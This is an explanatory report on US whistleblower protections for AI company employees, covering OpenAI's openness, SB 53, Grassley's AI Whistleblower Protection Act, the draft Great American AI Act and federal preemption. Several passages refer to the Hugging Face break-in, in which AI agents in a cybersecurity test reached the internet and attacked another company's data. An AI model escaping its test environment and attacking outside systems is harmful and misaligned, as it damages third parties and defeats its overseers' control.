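There is good evidence that OpenAI became more guarded, but less evidence that news stories caused this. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of human-level AI. He told Fortune (2024) that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. He had left OpenAI in April, before the first Vox story, so the reporting on exit agreements cannot explain what he saw.

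Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, complained that the company had increasingly restricted his published research, according to Fortune (2024). WIRED later reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about economic research with negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over this (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*). One of them, Tom Cunningham, went to METR.

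A company that sells AI to employers has a commercial reason not to publish forecasts of mass unemployment, regardless of press coverage. Lobbying is another likely reason. These accounts also come mostly from people who were unhappy enough to leave, although several describe the same trend.

The researchers' denial that they leaked to The Information is the clearest sign that press coverage may have harmed openness. They probably would not have denied it unless somebody suspected them. If that suspicion contributed to their dismissal, a story about safety helped get safety researchers fired. OpenAI has not linked the dismissal to the story.

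In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's mission alignment team, responded on X that this did not seem great, while acknowledging that the post might put Achiam's whole career at risk. OpenAI is not known to have punished Achiam. The episode shows that a senior employee could criticise the company openly but considered it risky.

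### Signs of more openness

Former staff have become much more willing to criticise the companies under their own names. According to Goldman's *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, a group of former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking California's attorney general to protect the company's non-profit mission. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, some of them very publicly. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril". A researcher leaving OpenAI wrote an essay for The New York Times about her "deep reservations" over advertising on ChatGPT, which she feared could be used to manipulate people.

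However, departures are an imperfect measure of how freely employees can speak, because people may speak out when they resign precisely because they could not do so at work. Brundage's case is more encouraging, because he listed Altman among those who commented on drafts of his farewell post. But he did not openly attack OpenAI in it, and mostly criticised AI companies in general.

It is harder to assess whether current employees can speak more freely. All the current OpenAI employees who signed the open letter of June 2024 did so anonymously. In February 2026 an OpenAI engineer wrote on X about feeling "the existential threat that AI is posing", but the engineer was expressing worry about the technology, not criticizing OpenAI.

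Employees who stay also have better internal channels, at least on paper. OpenAI and Anthropic have published reporting policies, and SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send monthly updates to anyone who reports through their anonymous channels and to brief their boards every quarter. But LawAI found that employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, while the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. A researcher with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed them.

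No company is known to have published how many employees use these channels or what happens to their reports. A low number would be hard to interpret, because staff might have few concerns or might not trust the channels. It would be more informative to know how often a report delayed a launch or changed a test, and whether the person who made it still worked at the company a year later.

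## Has the reporting led to any federal law?

No federal law is known to have resulted from the reporting. Chuck Grassley, Brian Schatz and Lori Trahan all wrote to OpenAI in 2024 and later sponsored proposals to protect AI employees who report dangers. Congress is not known to have passed any of these proposals by early December 2026. In September 2026, one researcher's resignation post drew far more members of Congress into the debate than the investigative stories had. They proposed many bills, but House leaders planned no vote on AI safety before the election recess.

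### From the letters to a bill

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the Senate on 15 May 2025. Its five original co-sponsors were two Republicans and three Democrats, including Schatz. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that two California representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, would lead a matching bill in the House.

The sponsors justified the bill by pointing to the companies' contracts. According to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements were discouraging current and former employees from going to the federal government. In his announcement, reproduced by Capitol Releases, Grassley mentioned his 2024 letter to Sam Altman about such agreements. He had cited The Washington Post in that letter, so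 the reporting is part of the bill's history. But Grassley had other reasons to act and might well have written the same bill without the articles.

The bill has made little progress. It went to the Senate's health and labor committee, chaired by Bill Cassidy, rather than to Judiciary, which Grassley chairs. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill. As of June 2026, more than a year after it was introduced, the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026) showed one additional co-sponsor and no further action.

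### What the bill would protect

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers reports of three kinds of problem, including violations of federal law connected with AI and security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. William Saunders, for example, claimed that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have taken the company's best models. An employee who reported such a lapse under the act would not have to show that anyone was in danger.

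The third is a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Most of this wording comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which has covered federal employees for decades. In their cases, courts have looked at how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm is. An employee who says that a particular test environment has an open route to the internet is describing a specific danger, but a complaint that management has become reckless is probably too general.

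The employee needs only a reasonable belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors at companies of any size. It protects them if they go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, their own manager, or a colleague with the power to act, but not if they go to a reporter.

Someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not decided within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. If a company dismissed an engineer earning $300,000 a year and she won after two years, it would owe her $1.2 million, twice her $600,000 in lost pay, before interest and costs. That is less than the roughly $1.7 million of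 vested equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk in 2024. The bill doesn't mention equity, though it allows "any other appropriate remedy", which might include it.

Employees could not sign these rights away. In particular, a company could not hold them to a clause that sends disputes to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court and usually keeps the evidence from the public. Many employers put such a clause in the contract on the first day, before anyone has a complaint.

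### A danger that breaks no law

Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether existing whistleblower law would protect an AI company employee who reports a safety problem that breaks no law. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had noticed in June 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity test could reach the internet. She warns her managers, who reply that the schedule can't slip, and she then writes to a senator. No law forbids running a test with that flaw. Sayidali and colleagues use a similar example, based on the Hugging Face break-in.

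SB 53 would help her if OpenAI had promised an isolated environment in its published framework, because she could report the broken promise to California's attorney general. Otherwise she would need reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe on the scale the law defines, but the agents in the real attack are known to have reached only five customer datasets. Under Grassley's bill, she would need to believe that the danger was substantial and specific and that her managers had not dealt with it. Their answer about the schedule would be good evidence that they had not.

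Her case would be harder if the managers had set up a working group. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, that a company could point to any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that the employee had nothing to report. They say no other federal whistleblower law has such a condition, and they want Congress to delete it. They may overstate the problem when they describe a double burden of proof, since the bill protects anyone who *reasonably believes* that the company failed to respond. But employees and their lawyers would have to wait years for courts to decide what counts as an appropriate response.

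### What supporters would change

Gitau and colleagues support the bill and list a good many other gaps. Several of them bear directly on what happened at OpenAI.

Outside evaluators are not covered if the AI company doesn't pay them. A researcher at a group like METR may see that a company has reported its test results selectively, but the researcher works for METR and has no contract with the company. A similar problem arose under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 corporate fraud law whose whistleblower section Grassley helped write. Gitau and colleagues recount how he and Senator Patrick Leahy later protested that narrow readings of that section had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress eventually amended the law.

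The bill also protects reports of lawbreaking only when the law is federal. An employee who told the authorities that a company had broken SB 53 would have to rely on California's protection, unless the breach also involved a substantial danger. Because there are few federal AI laws, this part of the bill would have little effect at first.

The bill prevents a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against someone who has made a protected report, but it does not stop the company from asking for one. Employees who don't know their rights may think the agreement still binds them. The analysis therefore recommends a ban modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission rule that OpenAI's whistleblowers invoked in 2024. It also proposes explicit protection for equity and fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. A company with revenue of $5 billion could be fined up to $50 million,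 compared with the $10,000 that California can fine a company for retaliation.

Finally, the analysis proposes protecting people who go public after other channels have failed or when the danger is imminent. The signatories of the June 2024 open letter asked AI companies for nearly the same protection. Without this protection, Grassley's bill would not have covered the insiders who talked to the press in 2024. Like SB 53, the bill also would not have resolved Kokotajlo's dispute over equity, because he had made no report to the authorities.

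Employers could object to the breadth of Grassley's bill. Its definition of AI covers almost any software that learns from data, so a hospital or a bank could face claims as easily as OpenAI could. An employee could also give trade secrets to any of the 535 members of Congress. SB 53 applies to far fewer companies, partly because its sponsors needed the industry's support. Grassley's bill has not yet advanced far enough for its sponsors to have to bargain in the same way.

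### The defence bill

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons filed nearly the same whistleblower protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets policy for the armed forces. Congress passes it every year, so members try to attach proposals that would otherwise wait in committee.

Filing an amendment is easy. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists at least 90 that senators submitted in connection with the defence bill that day. The Senate ordered them "to lie on the table", which means a senator may call them up later, though many such amendments never get a vote.

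The Grassley–Coons amendment is not known to have been adopted. According to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Negotiators for the two chambers can still add or drop provisions when they agree on a final text, so the whistleblower protections could still become law through the bill. But House leaders, who have shown little interest in regulating AI, would have to agree.

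### The Great American AI Act

Trahan made a much larger proposal in June 2026, when she and Obernolte released a 269-page discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Great American AI Act* (2026). It borrows heavily from SB 53, including published frameworks and the same deadlines for reporting incidents, but would be stricter in two respects. Large developers would have to hire licensed independent auditors twice a year, a requirement that California's legislators had considered and dropped. And the maximum fine of $1 million would apply to each day a violation continues, so a company could owe about $30 million for a month-long violation.

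The draft's whistleblower section copies most of Grassley's procedures and remedies, including the bar on forced arbitration, but defines what employees may report differently. An "AI violation" in the draft means only a breach of federal law. Dangers that break no law are covered through a cross-reference to the statute for federal employees, which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A court would probably read this as giving private employees the same right, without the troublesome condition about an appropriate response. But employees deciding whether to risk their jobs shouldn't have to infer that right from a cross-reference.

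| | Grassley's bill | Draft Great American AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger that breaks no law | Substantial and specific danger, if the company has not responded appropriately | Probably protected, through the cross-reference | Catastrophic risk only, and only for covered employees |
| Security lapse that could let someone steal a model | Protected | No separate protection | No separate protection |
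| Contractors | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Lost pay after retaliation | Double | Double | Not specified |
| Disclosure to the press | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

In July 2026, House members introduced the Frontier Act, which draws on the draft but is narrower and proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan and Obernolte were still promoting the bill in mid-September, when the debate in Congress had become much more intense.

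### One resignation post

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is out. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported his warning. Dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). By comparison, eight members had signed the three letters to OpenAI in the summer of 2024.

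Reuters found that the reaction was broader than it had been to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and included members of Congress who rarely join debates about AI (BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026)). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Greg Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.

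Coxon's post contained no leaked contract or test schedule, but its claim was simple and anyone could see why it mattered. To follow the 2024 stories, readers first had to understand vested equity or computing budgets. Named employees also confirmed that they held the belief Coxon described, which is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation and made it hard to dismiss him as one disgruntled man. The belief itself could still be mistaken. One senior Democrat told Axios anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

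Axios also reported that Coxon gave up his equity. Kokotajlo's willingness to give up his own had made him more credible in 2024. The two sacrifices may not be comparable, because employees often earn no equity in their first few months, and there is no indication that Anthropic took back any equity Coxon had already earned.

OpenAI gave way within a week after Vox exposed a clause that the company could delete. Coxon's broader warning described a danger that no such deletion could fix, so members of Congress turned to proposals they already favored. Lieu promoted a bill, written with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas mentioned legislation on catastrophic risks that he was preparing with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in July that he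 had been working on it "for quite a while".

### What the Hugging Face break-in added

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill, which would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They had introduced it in September 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes their letter to congressional leaders, in which they argued that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do online, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

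The break-in and similar incidents thus gave them evidence that was missing from Coxon's forecast. Sceptics could counter a prediction about the end of the decade with one of their own, but they could not deny that agents had attacked another company. The incidents had also changed OpenAI's position. The day after Coxon's post, the company said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements because it was concerned that AI could accelerate its own development.

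Congress had known about the Hugging Face incident for seven weeks by then, and only a handful of members had written to OpenAI about it, so the incident alone did not produce the September rush. Coxon's post probably would not have done so alone either, since earlier staff warnings had drawn a smaller response. The post seems to have brought attention to a problem that the incident had already made believable. The approaching election may also have helped, and the timing makes these causes impossible to separate.

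The push for legislation soon met resistance. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI safety before a six-week recess that ran past the November election. He said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. In the same month, on the day a voluntary accord on AI was signed, Cruz blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. Such an accord has the same weakness as the companies' 2023 White House commitments, because a company can break it without breaking any law. Many Democrats talked instead about legislating in 2027 if they won a majority.

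### Could Congress undo what the states have done?

Federal action could also leave AI employees with less protection than they have now. Under the U.S. Constitution, federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law, and Congress can also preempt all state regulation of a subject. That would matter here because California has so far done more than Congress to make the companies' promises legally binding.

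Republicans in Congress first tried to preempt state AI laws in the summer of 2025. The House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove its own version of the provision (Bill Sponsor, 2025, *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*). Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who also co-sponsored Grassley's bill, proposed the amendment. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were seeking support for preemption again in November. They again failed to get it through Congress.

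Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later. But state legislators considering a stronger law now have to weigh the risk of a federal lawsuit and the loss of broadband money.

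The Great American AI Act would bar states by statute, which the order could not do, from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use the models. A document from Trahan's office says the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft makes no distinction between federalizing state laws and preempting them.

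There is a reasonable case for one national rule. A company that loses control of a model has 15 days to tell California and, from January 2027, will have 72 hours to tell New York. A third state could add another form and deadline. A model released in one state is available in all of them. Federal agencies also have testers and classified intelligence that no state attorney general has. Trahan's office argued that standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers "can be better implemented at the federal level", and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce them.

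Critics reply that Congress moves more slowly than AI develops. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states.

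For whistleblowers, the trade might be a good one at first. Contractors would gain protection that SB 53 doesn't give them, and employees could report dangers well short of a catastrophe. An engineer who reported a skipped safety test could still cite a violation, because the federal act would replace California's duties with similar ones. But the draft's transparency and audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Preemption would expire too, which could let state laws take effect again, but a later Congress could extend the ban on state laws and let the federal duties lapse. Carson's objection is therefore strongest against preemption without a durable federal rule, like the version the House voted for in 2025.

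California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack would probably survive the draft act. Rob Bonta based it on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance, which don't specifically regulate AI development. OpenAI could still argue that a court order changing how it tests its models would amount to such regulation.
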